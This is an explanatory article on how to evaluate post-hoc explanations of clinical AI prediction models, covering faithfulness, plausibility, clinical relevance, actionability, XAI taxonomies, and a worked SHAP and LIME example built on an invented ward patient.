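# Judging explanations of medical AI: clinical relevance, actionability and expert review

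## What is being explained, and what a reviewer has to judge

Explainable AI is a branch of computer science that tries to make the output of artificial intelligence understandable to the people who use it. In medicine it mostly deals with prediction models, which use a patient's record or scan to estimate how likely the patient is to have a disease or come to harm. Many of these models are too complicated for anyone to follow, so developers run a second method on the finished model to produce a post-hoc explanation, which describes how the model behaves or why it gave a particular output for a particular patient.

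Someone has to judge whether an explanation is good enough for clinical work, but this often doesn't happen. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) cites a review of 512 articles on explainable AI, of which almost 60% contained no evaluation and only 8% included a qualitative evaluation with experts in the field. Evaluation is difficult partly because an explanation can be good in one sense and useless or harmful in another.

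### Prediction models and black boxes

A clinical prediction model uses predictors to estimate an outcome. A predictor is anything someone can measure or record about a patient, such as age or systolic blood pressure. The outcome is a diagnosis or event. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline on reporting such models, distinguishes diagnostic models, which estimate whether a condition is present now, from prognostic models, which estimate whether something will happen later. Clinicians use the estimate to help decide whether to order more tests, watch a patient more closely or start a treatment.

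Hospital wards have used models for years to spot patients who are getting worse. A nurse can work out one of the older ones, the Modified Early Warning Score, by hand. Later scores used logistic regression, which is essentially a weighted sum of the inputs and can be calculated in a spreadsheet. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer model that combines 97 inputs through gradient-boosted trees, a large set of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. eCARTv5 estimates the risk that a patient will die on the ward or move to intensive care within 24 hours. When the Modified Early Warning Score rises, the nurse can see which item raised it, but nobody can find that out for eCARTv5 by reading its trees.

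Hospitals accept this because the newer model predicts better. In the records of almost 1.8 million admissions, when a set of observations that preceded a deterioration was paired with one that did not, eCARTv5 ranked the first set higher about 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the Modified Early Warning Score.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a "black box" if it is proprietary or too complicated for a human to understand. eCARTv5 is too complicated, while the Deterioration Index from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, is proprietary. Hundreds of hospitals have adopted the index since its release in 2017, according to *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*. The reason a model is a black box matters because a company can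 end the secrecy by publishing its model, but publishing a complicated model doesn't make it easier to understand.

Rudin advises building transparent models, which a person can understand directly, instead of explaining black boxes. For data made up of meaningful measurements, such as ward observations, Rudin argues that simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones. The eCARTv5 figures do not refute this, because Churpek and colleagues compared their model with existing scores, not with a transparent model fitted to the same 97 inputs. But black boxes are in use, so their explanations still need to be judged.

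A post-hoc explanation gives the clinician a claim about the model that may be false. It does not change the model or its prediction.

### An invented patient

Suppose a ward model gives a patient a 34% risk of deterioration, against an average of 10% for all the patients it scores. The patient, the model and the numbers are invented. The 10% is deliberately round, and on the high side: Churpek and colleagues put clinical deterioration at up to 5% of hospitalised patients. Beside the risk, the screen shows an explanation that splits the difference from the average among the inputs, in percentage points:

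10 (average) + 12 (respiratory rate) + 8 (lactate) + 4 (length of stay) = 34

To keep the sum short, all the other inputs together contribute zero. This kind of explanation is called a feature attribution, and SHAP, a widely used method, produces attributions that add up in this way, starting from the average prediction. Respiratory rate and length of stay on the ward are realistic inputs, since both were among the five most influential predictors in the model from *Development and validation of an early warning model for hospitalized COVID-19 patients*.

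Respiratory rate is the number of breaths a patient takes per minute. The normal range is 12 to 20, according to Resuscitation Council UK's *The ABCDE Approach* (2015), and a rate that is above 25 or rising is a warning that the patient may deteriorate suddenly. The invented patient's chart shows 26.

The invented patient's lactate is raised. Lactate is a substance the body makes when it breaks down glucose, and a blood test can measure it within minutes. Doctors long read a high level as a sign that the tissues were short of oxygen. Bakker and Singer (2026), in *How to use lactate levels to guide septic shock resuscitation*, prefer to treat it as an indicator of bodily stress. A high level is associated with a higher risk of death. But adrenaline, the diabetes drug metformin, or a failing liver or kidneys can also raise lactate when oxygen is plentiful, so a clinician who sees a high level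 knows that something is wrong but must still find out what.

Length of stay is simply how many days the patient has been on the ward. It measures nothing in the body.

The sum above is a local explanation, which covers a single patient's prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all patients. For example, Churpek and colleagues ranked eCARTv5's inputs by importance and found that the highest respiratory rate of the past 24 hours came first. That ranking does not show what drove any single prediction, since a patient who is breathing normally may have a high score because of blood pressure.

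Either kind of explanation describes the model and does not show what causes what in the patient. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends such explanations but grants that they are not, in general, evidence of causal effects. The 12 points for respiratory rate do not mean that slower breathing would make the patient 12 points safer. A sedative would slow the breathing and probably lower the model's output, but the patient might well be in more danger.

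### Four questions about one explanation

**Is it true of the model?** This is a question of faithfulness, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Faithfulness is sometimes called "fidelity" or "truthfulness". For the invented patient, the reviewer has to judge whether respiratory rate really raised the output by about 12 points.

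An explanation that is faithful to the model can look absurd to a doctor. Churpek and colleagues note that clinicians tend to order a lactate test only when a patient is already getting worse. A model trained on such records can learn to treat any lactate result as a sign of danger, whatever its value. If the lactate in the invented case came back normal and the explanation still assigned it 8 points, a doctor would call that nonsense, but it might be exactly what the model computed. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives a similar case from imaging, in which a flawed classifier separates sick from healthy people by the patient information printed in the background of the scan. A heatmap that highlights the printing correctly shows what that classifier used.

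Plausibility is whether an explanation agrees with medical belief. Definitions differ slightly. Jacovi and Goldberg mean how convincing the explanation is to people, while Lago and colleagues mean how closely it matches what human experts have marked as the right answer. Both definitions depend on human judgment. The original explanation of the invented patient does well on either one, since any ward doctor would expect fast breathing and a raised lactate to matter.

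Suppose that the model had relied on how often the nurses took observations, because worried nurses check more often, but the explanation method had credited respiratory rate, which tends to be high in the same patients. Every reviewer would approve of the explanation, even though it would be false. Rudin describes the same error in criminal justice. A model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history may never use race, but because race is correlated with both, an explanation based on race can reproduce the predictions quite well. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the person relying on it has no reason to doubt it.

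They also conclude that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. An expert panel's approval is therefore evidence only of plausibility. Faithfulness has to be tested on the model itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats how to do this as an open problem, since the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary from task to task.

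A reviewer should not expect an explanation to be perfectly faithful to the model. Rudin points out that a perfectly faithful explanation would be identical to the model, and concludes that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, nobody can trust any of them. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that perfect faithfulness is out of reach, but conclude that researchers should measure how faithful a method is, for which models and which inputs. Their view is more workable in a hospital, where staff already rely on tests with known error rates, but it holds only if somebody has measured the explanation method's error.

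**Does it bear on the decision?** An explanation is clinically relevant if it addresses the question the clinician is deciding for this patient. An explanation can be true and believable without doing this. Lago and colleagues give the example of assessing breast density from a mammogram, where the explanation has to concern the dense tissue. In the invented case, the 4 points for length of stay may be accurate, and they are believable because people who stay longer tend to be sicker. But they don't help a doctor decide at midnight whether to call the intensive care team. The lactate does help, because it bears directly on whether the patient is in trouble now.

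**Does it help choose a next step?** An explanation is actionable if it helps the clinician choose an action and justify it, which is a narrower requirement than relevance. The 8 points for lactate are relevant, but on their own they are mostly not actionable, because they do not distinguish a patient who needs fluid from one who needs to stop metformin. Acting on the number anyway can do harm. Bakker and Singer report a later analysis of a septic shock trial in which some patients' lactate had not fallen properly after two hours and staff continued treatment to improve blood flow. Those patients appeared to do worse as a result.

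The 12 points for respiratory rate are more useful. Nurses count breaths by hand, and *Robust Non-Contact Monitoring of Respiratory Rate using a Depth Camera* cites a study of 79 registered nurses which found that charts often contain a rate that nobody had assessed. If half the extra risk depends on that entry, the obvious step is to go to the bedside and count again. Recounting would be sound advice even if the explanation were unfaithful and the model had relied on something else. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate how an unfaithful explanation can still be useful with an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

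### Who asks for explanations

Developers want explanations for debugging, so they need faithfulness above all. Implausible explanations are often the valuable ones for them because they can expose a model that needs repair, such as one that scores patients on whether they had a blood test. Lago and colleagues describe a developer who traces a bias against one group to unbalanced training data and then collects more data.

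Clinicians have to decide whether to use a model's output for the patient in front of them. At eCARTv5's high-risk threshold, only 14% of scores preceded a deterioration within 24 hours, so a doctor has good reason to ask why an alarm was raised. Röber and colleagues interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands, one of whom wanted to know in advance what could go wrong and how to prevent it, which is a request for actionability. The group tended to prefer feature attributions because they were quick to read, though some found them too simple to believe. About half also asked, unprompted, for information that no explanation of a single prediction contains, including what data the model was built on and how it had been validated. Eleven people recruited by word of mouth cannot be taken to represent the profession, but their requests are specific enough to be useful.

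Hospitals and regulators decide whether a model reaches the ward. A regulator wants to compare products on the same terms, and Lago and colleagues propose a standard card for each explanation method, listing its intended user, known failures and measured performance, but they set no pass mark. A hospital also has to ask whether the model works on its own patients, which an explanation cannot settle. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, found that the accuracy of Epic's Deterioration Index, on the same ranking measure as above, ranged from 63% in one group of COVID-19 patients to 85% at one hospital in Connecticut. Cinà and colleagues assume that a model will be validated and see explanations as an addition to validation, for instance as a way to discard a clinically implausible model before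 anyone pays for a trial.

### The order of the work

An assessor first identifies the kind of explanation, because a heatmap and a list of feature contributions show different things and go wrong in different ways. The next step is to judge clinical relevance and actionability. A clinician can make a first judgement of both from a few cases and a clear statement of the decision to be made, and an explanation that could not affect any decision is hardly worth testing further. The assessor then tests faithfulness, which requires computing time but no expert panel.

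Lago and colleagues also wait until an explanation has passed easier checks before running studies with medical experts, to save the experts' time. However, their sequence puts plausibility before fidelity. This order is risky because, if applied strictly, it would reject the heatmap that correctly exposed the flawed classifier in their own example. It is safer to check first whether an implausible explanation is true of the model.

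Explanations that pass the earlier checks go through a structured expert review, followed by an analysis of the ratings that includes how far the reviewers agreed with one another. The reviewers' objections should be examined separately, because an explanation that is faithful to the model but medically strange may point to a fault in the model. Prose explanations written by a language model go through the same steps, with more caution about how convincing they sound. Finally, clinicians make the decision with and without the explanation, to test whether it improves their decisions.

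## Identifying the kind of explanation: the taxonomy of Arrieta et al.

An assessor who knows what kind of explanation is on the screen also knows roughly what it claims and how it could be wrong. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) reviewed about 400 works and sorted the methods they found into a taxonomy. The survey appeared in a journal in 2020, so other authors usually cite it as Arrieta et al., 2020. It has 9,856 citations in Scopus, a database of academic papers.

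Arrieta et al. call an AI explainable if it gives a particular audience details or reasons that make its workings "clear or easy to understand". The same explanation can therefore work for one audience but not another. A ward doctor would probably follow the sum for the invented patient, 10 + 12 + 8 + 4 = 34, while the patient's family might not understand it.

The definition requires clarity but does not mention truth, so a false explanation that every doctor understood would seem to meet it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues quote an older definition that also requires an explanation to be an accurate proxy for the system that made the decision, and they warn against oversimplifying a model to suit its audience. But a team that cites only the main definition has not committed itself to faithfulness.

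The survey lists five audiences for explanations: doctors and other expert users, developers, regulators, managers of organisations that use a model, and people affected by the model's decisions. Those affected want to understand their situation and check that they were treated fairly. A panel of doctors belongs to only the first audience, so its ratings can't show whether patients would understand an explanation.

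Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also collected nine goals that researchers give for wanting explanations. Trustworthiness is confidence that the model will act as intended. Causality means finding relationships that someone could test as causes. Transferability means knowing a model's limits well enough to reuse it elsewhere, and informativeness means giving users what they need to relate the model's answer to their own decision. Confidence, in this list, refers to the model's stability. The others are fairness, accessibility (letting non-technical people help improve the model), interactivity, and privacy awareness, which covers what a model may have stored about people. Informativeness is by far the most common goal in the literature they reviewed, and they found only one work that pursued privacy.

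Informativeness is also the goal closest to clinical relevance, because Arrieta et al. point out that the problem a model solves differs from the problem its user faces. The invented ward model estimates a probability, while the doctor has to decide whether to call intensive care. None of the nine goals is explicitly to improve the user's decisions.

### Transparent models

The taxonomy's main division is between transparent models and models that need a post-hoc explanation. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues recognise three levels of transparency, each of which includes the one before it:

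- **Algorithmically transparent.** An expert can work out by mathematical analysis how the model will behave.
- **Decomposable.** In addition, every input, parameter and calculation makes sense on its own, without further tools.
- **Simulatable.** In addition, the model is small enough for a person to think through as a whole.

The Modified Early Warning Score is simulatable, since a nurse can calculate it by hand. A logistic regression with forty ordinary ward measurements would be decomposable, but few people could keep the whole model in mind. If its inputs were heavily processed quantities that no clinician recognised, it would not be decomposable either. A decision tree can belong to any of the three levels, depending on its size and inputs. A supplier who calls a model "transparent" because it is a decision tree has therefore not shown that a doctor can follow it.

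Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, dislikes the word "transparent" for a related reason. Someone with all the weights of a neural network can see everything in it but most likely still will not understand it.

Large sets of trees, such as the gradient-boosted trees in eCARTv5, fail at all three levels. According to Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, developers usually explain these models by simplification or feature relevance, and image-reading networks by feature relevance or visualisation. Like Rudin, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues think that a more complex model may be no more accurate when the data are well structured and the inputs are good.

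If a screen shows the actual points of a hand-calculated score, the display is the model, so there is no separate explanation to test for faithfulness. People can still misread the display, however. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite a study in which users estimated outcomes correctly in 10% of cases when they saw probabilities and in 46% when they saw natural frequencies, which are counts such as "34 of every 100 patients". The invented patient's 34% might be easier to use in that form, whatever explanation accompanies it.

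### Six families applied to one patient

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues distinguish six families of post-hoc explanation for models that are not transparent. The table applies each family to the invented patient, and all of its details are also invented.

| Family | What goes in | What comes out | What a clinician sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The patient's record and the model's output | A sentence or a logical statement | "High risk, mainly because of fast breathing and a raised lactate" |
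| Visual | The record, with one input varied over its whole range | A picture of the model's behaviour | A curve of risk against respiratory rate, with a dot at 26 breaths and 34% |
| Local | The record and slightly altered copies of it | A description that holds close to this patient | "Around a rate of 26, each extra breath per minute adds about 2 points" |
| By example | The record and a store of past records | Past patients who resemble this one | Three earlier patients with risks between 31% and 37%, and what happened to them |
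| By simplification | Thousands of records, each with the model's output | A small new model that imitates the original | A short decision tree in which a rate above 24 and a raised lactate lead to 31% |
| Feature relevance | The record and other patients' records for comparison | A number for each input | Respiratory rate +12, lactate +8, length of stay +4 |

The small tree gives 31% where the ward model gave 34%. A gap like this is normal when one model imitates another, and a reviewer should ask how large it usually is. The reviewer should also be careful with the examples. A doctor may find what happened to three earlier patients more interesting than anything about the model, but it doesn't show how the model reached 34%.

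### How SHAP arrives at 12 and 8

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known feature relevance method. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the gain is the difference between this patient's predicted risk and the average.

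The calculation starts from what the model would predict if it had only some of the inputs. Leaving length of stay aside, suppose the invented patient's risk is 10% with neither respiratory rate nor lactate, 20% with respiratory rate alone, 16% with lactate alone and 30% with both. Respiratory rate alone adds 10 points and lactate alone adds 6, but together they add 20. The remaining 4 points arise only from the combination, so the credit each input gets depends on which one the model receives first. SHAP averages each input's credit over both orders.

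| Order | Respiratory rate adds | Lactate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| Lactate first | 30 − 16 = 14 | 16 − 10 = 6 |
| Average | 12 | 8 |

Length of stay adds 4 points whenever it enters, so its share is 4, and the total comes to 34%.

For any number of inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

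F is the set of all inputs, and S is a group of inputs that does not contain i. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one. |S| and |F| are the numbers of inputs in S and F, and f(S) is the prediction when the model has only the inputs in S. The second bracket is what i adds to that group. The first is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three inputs, respiratory rate can come after nothing, after lactate, after length of stay or after both, and the formula gives

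(1/3 × 10) + (1/6 × 14) + (1/6 × 10) + (1/3 × 14) = 12

Lundberg and Lee show that SHAP is the only way of giving each input one number that has three properties. The numbers add up to the prediction (local accuracy). An absent input gets zero (missingness). An input's number does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes the same or more, whatever the other inputs are (consistency).

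These guarantees are narrower than they may sound to a clinician. If the invented patient's respiratory rate had not been measured, the prediction would be 10 + 6 + 4 = 20%, a drop of 14 points, although the chart attributes 12 to respiratory rate. The chart also does not show that 4 points came from the combination, so it would look the same for a model in which respiratory rate always added 12 points and lactate always added 8.

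SHAP also has to estimate what a model would predict without some of its inputs. Most models can't run with gaps in arbitrary places, so SHAP fills each gap with values from other patients and averages the resulting predictions. Strictly, those values should come from patients who match the current patient on the inputs the model does have, but the software often treats the inputs as independent. Fast breathing and a high lactate probably tend to occur together, so this shortcut can give the model combinations that were rare in its training data. A reviewer should ask which patients served as the comparison group and whether the software assumed independence.

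Calculating every term by brute force is rarely possible. The 97 inputs of eCARTv5, for example, form about 10²⁹ groups. Lundberg and Lee therefore describe ways to estimate the values from samples, and faster methods that use the structure of a particular type of model.

### LIME and surrogate models

LIME is older than SHAP and works by imitation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain one prediction of any classifier without looking inside. For the invented patient, the software would make several thousand altered copies of the record and run each through the ward model. It would then fit a weighted sum of a few inputs to the results, counting the copies most like the patient more heavily. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

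L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g imitates the original model f, π sets how much each copy counts according to its closeness to the patient, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the result with a patient whom a model has diagnosed with flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

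"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, acknowledges the method's main weakness: if the original model is highly non-linear even among patients very similar to this one, no weighted sum can describe it faithfully. However, the software can measure how well the weighted sum matches the original model's outputs on the altered copies of the patient's data, and show the user the result. A reviewer who receives LIME explanations without that figure should ask for it.

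Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and SHAP belong to the same mathematical class, since both give each input a number and add the numbers up. But Ribeiro and colleagues chose LIME's rule for closeness by judgement, and with that rule the numbers may not add up to the prediction or may violate consistency. Lundberg and Lee derived a particular rule with which the same kind of regression yields Shapley values.

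A surrogate model can also imitate the original for all patients at once. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) fitted a single decision tree to a random forest that estimated diabetes risk. A random forest combines the predictions of many trees. Their algorithm generates new cases and labels them with the forest's output, so that it has enough examples to build the tree. Reading the extracted trees revealed a causal issue, which a physician confirmed. Bastani and colleagues treat the tree as a description of the forest only if it approximates the forest well. Even then, good average agreement is weak evidence about one patient, because a tree that matched the invented ward model for 95% of patients could still fail to match it for this one.

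### Heatmaps and counterfactuals

A heatmap is a feature attribution for an image. The invented ward model reads no images, so suppose a second invented one reads the patient's chest X-ray and reports probable pneumonia. One way to make a heatmap is to cover a small region of the X-ray, run the model again, note how far the output falls, and repeat for every region. LIME can do something similar by greying out random sets of patches and fitting a weighted sum to the results. *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes a method that needs access to the network's internals. It uses gradients to measure how strongly the output would respond to small changes in the last convolutional layer, the final stage that still keeps track of position in the image. The result is a coarse map of the important regions.

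A heatmap might show the clinician a red patch over the lower right lung. The patch shows where the network found evidence, but not what the evidence was. The network may have responded to the infection or to a surgical drain there. A reviewer also needs the name of the method, because the word "heatmap" doesn't identify it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues complain that researchers use "saliency map", "heatmap", "neuron activation" and "attribution" with no consistency.

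A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would change the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) discusses using them to help people understand an automated decision, contest it, or get a different one in future. For the invented patient, the screen might show "With a respiratory rate of 18 instead of 26, the risk would be 19%, below the alarm threshold of 20%." Like the sum, this describes the model, not cause and effect in the patient. Anyone who can run the model can check it by entering 18. A lower lactate might also bring the risk below the threshold, so somebody has to decide which of several true counterfactuals the clinician sees.

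### The second taxonomy, for deep learning

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues add a separate taxonomy for deep learning (neural networks with many layers), extending an earlier scheme that sorts methods by what they explain. Some methods, including heatmaps and LIME, explain how a network processes an input or why that input led to a particular output. Others explain what information the network contains, whatever the input. A third group consists of networks designed to make their own behaviour easier to interpret.

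The authors compare the difference between processing and content to debugging ordinary software, where a programmer may look at the steps a program took or at the data it holds. A reviewer of the invented X-ray model might need both kinds of explanation. A heatmap of this patient's scan explains processing. To find out what the network contains, a developer could run thousands of scans through it and see which images most strongly activate each unit, a technique called network dissection. If one unit responded mainly to printed lettering, the developer would have found a likely fault even if this patient's heatmap looked perfect, but the finding would be of little use to a clinician treating the patient.

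The main taxonomy of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues lists attribution methods for image networks and for networks that process sequences under different headings. This taxonomy groups some of them together because they can be used to answer the same question.

### One chart in several families

The six families overlap because they mix three separate properties: scope (local), format (visual and text) and content (feature relevance, examples and simplified models). The invented patient's SHAP chart, for example, is a feature relevance explanation because it gives each input a number. It is also local because it concerns one patient, visual if the software draws the numbers as bars, and partly text if it has a caption.

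Speith makes this criticism of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues and of three similar taxonomies. Their diagrams place simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation side by side, as if each method belonged to only one of them, but LIME could plausibly go in all four. Speith also found that different authors classify the same method differently. One taxonomy lists counterfactuals under local explanations and another lists them under example-based explanations, while Barredo Arrieta and colleagues discuss them under feature relevance.

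The criticism is fair to the diagrams but a little unfair to the text, where Barredo Arrieta and colleagues state that LIME is both a simplification and a local explanation, and that many methods fit different branches depending on how one looks at them. Speith still recommends this type of taxonomy to newcomers because it covers so many methods. The overlap becomes a problem when someone uses the families to count or compare explanations. If one hospital records its SHAP charts as "visual" and another records the same charts as "feature relevance", their reviews will appear to cover different kinds of explanation.

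In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) avoided this by coding each explanation four times. They contrast their approach with that of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, who consider an explanation together with the method that produced it.

| Element | Possible values | The invented SHAP chart |
|---|---|---|
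| Generation | Local or global | Local |
| Abstraction (the content) | Feature importance, example-based, counterfactual, rule-based or data-centric | Feature importance |
| Format | Visual, textual or hybrid | Visual |
| Communication | Interactive or non-interactive | Non-interactive |

This scheme suits a clinical reviewer better because it can link a panel's complaint to something a developer can change. If doctors find the chart cluttered, the problem is the format, and the developer can redraw it without changing the calculation. If they object that nobody on a night shift cares about length of stay, the problem is the content.

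The data-centric category covers displays that explain a prediction through the data, for example by showing where a patient's lactate falls among the values of all patients on the ward. None of the six families corresponds to it. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found data-centric displays in 20 of the 82 user studies they reviewed, compared with 58 for feature importance, 14 for examples, 10 for rules and 8 for counterfactuals. Such a display can be accurate without showing anything about how the model used the lactate.

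The four codes don't record which method produced an explanation, and a reviewer needs to know this. A LIME chart and a SHAP chart would get identical codes, even though only SHAP's numbers must add up to the prediction. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues therefore record the method separately, using the taxonomy of Arrieta et al.

Speith proposes a single scheme that includes the method. Its dimensions are whether the explanation is built into the model or added afterwards, whether the method works for any model or only for one type, its scope, how it works, what kind of result it produces and the format of its output. A method may have more than one value on a dimension. For example, LIME produces both a surrogate model and feature relevance scores. This makes the scheme more complex, and Speith notes that an earlier list with more than 30 dimensions no longer provides an overview. For most clinical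 reviews, the four codes of Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues plus the exact name of the method should be enough.

Speith also suggests fidelity as a possible extra dimension and expects methods that use a model's internals to be more faithful than methods that treat the model as a black box. This expectation is reasonable but not safe to assume. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe a study in which three methods that use internals all failed to produce the correct explanation for simple linear networks, where that explanation can be worked out in theory.

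### What the label tells a reviewer

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, sorts papers by the type of explanation they produce, regardless of how the method constructs it. It does this because evaluation methods are often specific to one type. A reviewer who has identified what an explanation contains therefore knows which question to ask and roughly which test the model needs.

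| Kind of explanation | What to ask first | What to try on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Feature relevance, including heatmaps | Compared with which patients, or with what in place of the hidden part of the image? | Change the inputs with the highest scores and see how far the output moves |
| Simplified model | How closely does it match the original for patients like this one? | Run both on new records and compare |
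| Local description | How far from this patient does it hold? | Run slightly altered records |
| Examples | What makes these patients similar? | Check that the model treats them alike |
| Counterfactual | Could a real patient have this altered record? | Enter the altered record |

The table has no separate row for text or visual explanations. A reviewer can test a sentence about fast breathing as a claim about feature relevance, and can test a picture the same way once somebody has established what quantity it plots. When an explanation fits two rows, both apply, so a LIME chart needs the questions about feature relevance and those about imitation.

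A reviewer can't use a taxonomy to decide what counts as a good result on any of these tests. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues leave general measures of explanation quality as an open challenge for the research community. Part of the difficulty, they explain, is that a developer can show how much simpler a surrogate is by counting its parameters, but has no comparable measure for a picture or a paragraph. Even the parameter count measures only size. A tree with five branches may still imitate the original model poorly or split on things no doctor cares about. Six years later, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reported that researchers still had not agreed on an evaluation framework.

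The labels also don't indicate medical value. Suppose another invented model gave the same patient a 34% risk, and its SHAP chart attributed 20 of the 24 extra points to length of stay. That chart would get the same labels as the original under every scheme described here, although it would be much less clinically relevant.

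## Judging clinical relevance

A chart that shows length of stay as the main factor seems less relevant than one that shows breathing and lactate, but a reviewer has to be able to say why. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues looked for criteria by interviewing potential users of such explanations.

### What ten clinicians wanted

The ten clinicians worked at a children's hospital in Toronto, six in intensive care and four in the emergency department, and half were still in specialist training. Each considered an imaginary tool. In the intensive care scenario, an alarm warned of an imminent cardiac arrest that the clinician had not suspected. In the emergency scenario, a model put a patient who looked generally well into a high-risk group. In both scenarios the model's output contradicted the clinician's own judgement, so the answers may overstate how much explanation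 clinicians want when they agree with a model.

The clinicians repeatedly asked for feature importance, both for the individual patient and for patients in general. They also wanted to know how certain each prediction was, and suggested that the model report only very certain ones, because they already had too many alarms. Those in intensive care wanted to see which change in the patient's condition had led to the prediction. Clinicians liked the idea of seeing similar past patients when working out a diagnosis, but not when time was short. One senior clinician wanted the model's equation, unless it turned out to be too detailed to help.

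Tonekaboni and colleagues drew three criteria from these conversations. Potential actionability means an explanation should inform what the clinician does next. Consistency means it should change when the prediction changes, and should not change for reasons unrelated to the patient. Domain-appropriate representation, the criterion closest to clinical relevance, means the explanation suits the task and the setting.

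An input can be important to a model but irrelevant to the person reading the explanation. For example, if a model relies heavily on age, a faithful feature attribution would rank age near the top. But if the possible next steps are the same for a four-year-old and a fourteen-year-old, showing age takes up the reader's attention and cannot affect what they do. Age might still matter for another decision in the same hospital, such as working out a drug dose.

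However, leaving age out would hide one of the variables behind the model's decision, and four of the ten clinicians wanted to know those variables. If the chart came from SHAP, its numbers would also no longer add up to the prediction. A designer can avoid both problems by combining such inputs into a single line, for example "age and other background, +9", which the clinician can expand when there is time.

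These criteria are sensible questions, but they are not tested measures. Tonekaboni and colleagues did not score any real explanation against them. The clinicians all worked in acute care, and most already knew something about machine learning.

### Relevant to the disease, the task or the patient

Lago and colleagues consider an explanation clinically relevant if it gives the clinician information that the medical task requires. They distinguish relevance from plausibility, because experts can agree with an explanation that does not help with the task. In their breast-density example, a heatmap might highlight a small tumour instead of the dense tissue. A radiologist might well accept the tumour as an important finding, but highlighting it would not help to grade the density.

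Lago and colleagues place clinical relevance under "usefulness", together with interpretability, which is whether a non-expert in AI can understand the explanation. An explanation can be easy to understand and still be clinically irrelevant. They hold that only studies with medical professionals can assess usefulness. They demonstrated their other criteria on synthetic mammograms but did not run such a study, so they define clinical relevance but do not measure it.

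The definitions also conflict over what an explanation should be relevant to. The invented patient's lactate is relevant to severe infection in general. It is also relevant to the task of spotting patients who are getting worse, which is the level at which Lago and colleagues define relevance. But if the intensive care team is already at the bedside and has seen the result, the line about lactate adds little for this patient at this moment. Tonekaboni and colleagues use this narrowest sense when they point out that an alert may not help if the patient is already on the way to surgery.

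Members of a panel asked only to rate "clinical relevance" may therefore answer three different questions, which makes the average rating hard to interpret. The narrowest sense is the right one for an explanation on a ward screen, because that is how the clinician will encounter it. The broader senses are useful earlier, when a developer is choosing what the screen could show. Reviewers who work from stored records will find the narrow sense especially hard to judge, because a record rarely shows what the doctor knew at the time, so whoever prepares the cases has to add that information.

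### Two decisions about the invented patient

A reviewer can judge relevance in four steps:

1. Name the decision, the person who makes it, and what that person already knows.
2. List the evidence that bears on the decision, before looking at the explanation.
3. Compare the explanation with the list and mark anything superfluous.
4. Mark anything on the list that the explanation lacks, and find out whether the model lacks it too.

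Reviewers have to write the list before they see the chart, because a convincing chart influences what they think of. Someone who has just read "respiratory rate, lactate, length of stay" may write a similar list.

The table applies these steps to the original chart. The details are invented.

| | Calling the intensive care team tonight | Planning discharge |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The night doctor, at the bedside | The ward team, at its morning meeting |
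| What they know | The diagnosis, the breathing rate of 26, the days on the ward | The same, and the patient's progress so far |
| Evidence that bears on it | Respiratory rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, alertness, lactate, any agreed limits on treatment | Stable observations, walking, medicines, help at home, follow-up |
| Respiratory rate, +12 | Relevant | Relevant as a reason to wait |
| Lactate, +8 | Relevant | Relevant as a reason to wait |
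| Length of stay, +4 | Superfluous | Relevant, but already known |
| Missing | Oxygen level, blood pressure, alertness, limits on treatment | Walking, medicines, help at home, follow-up |

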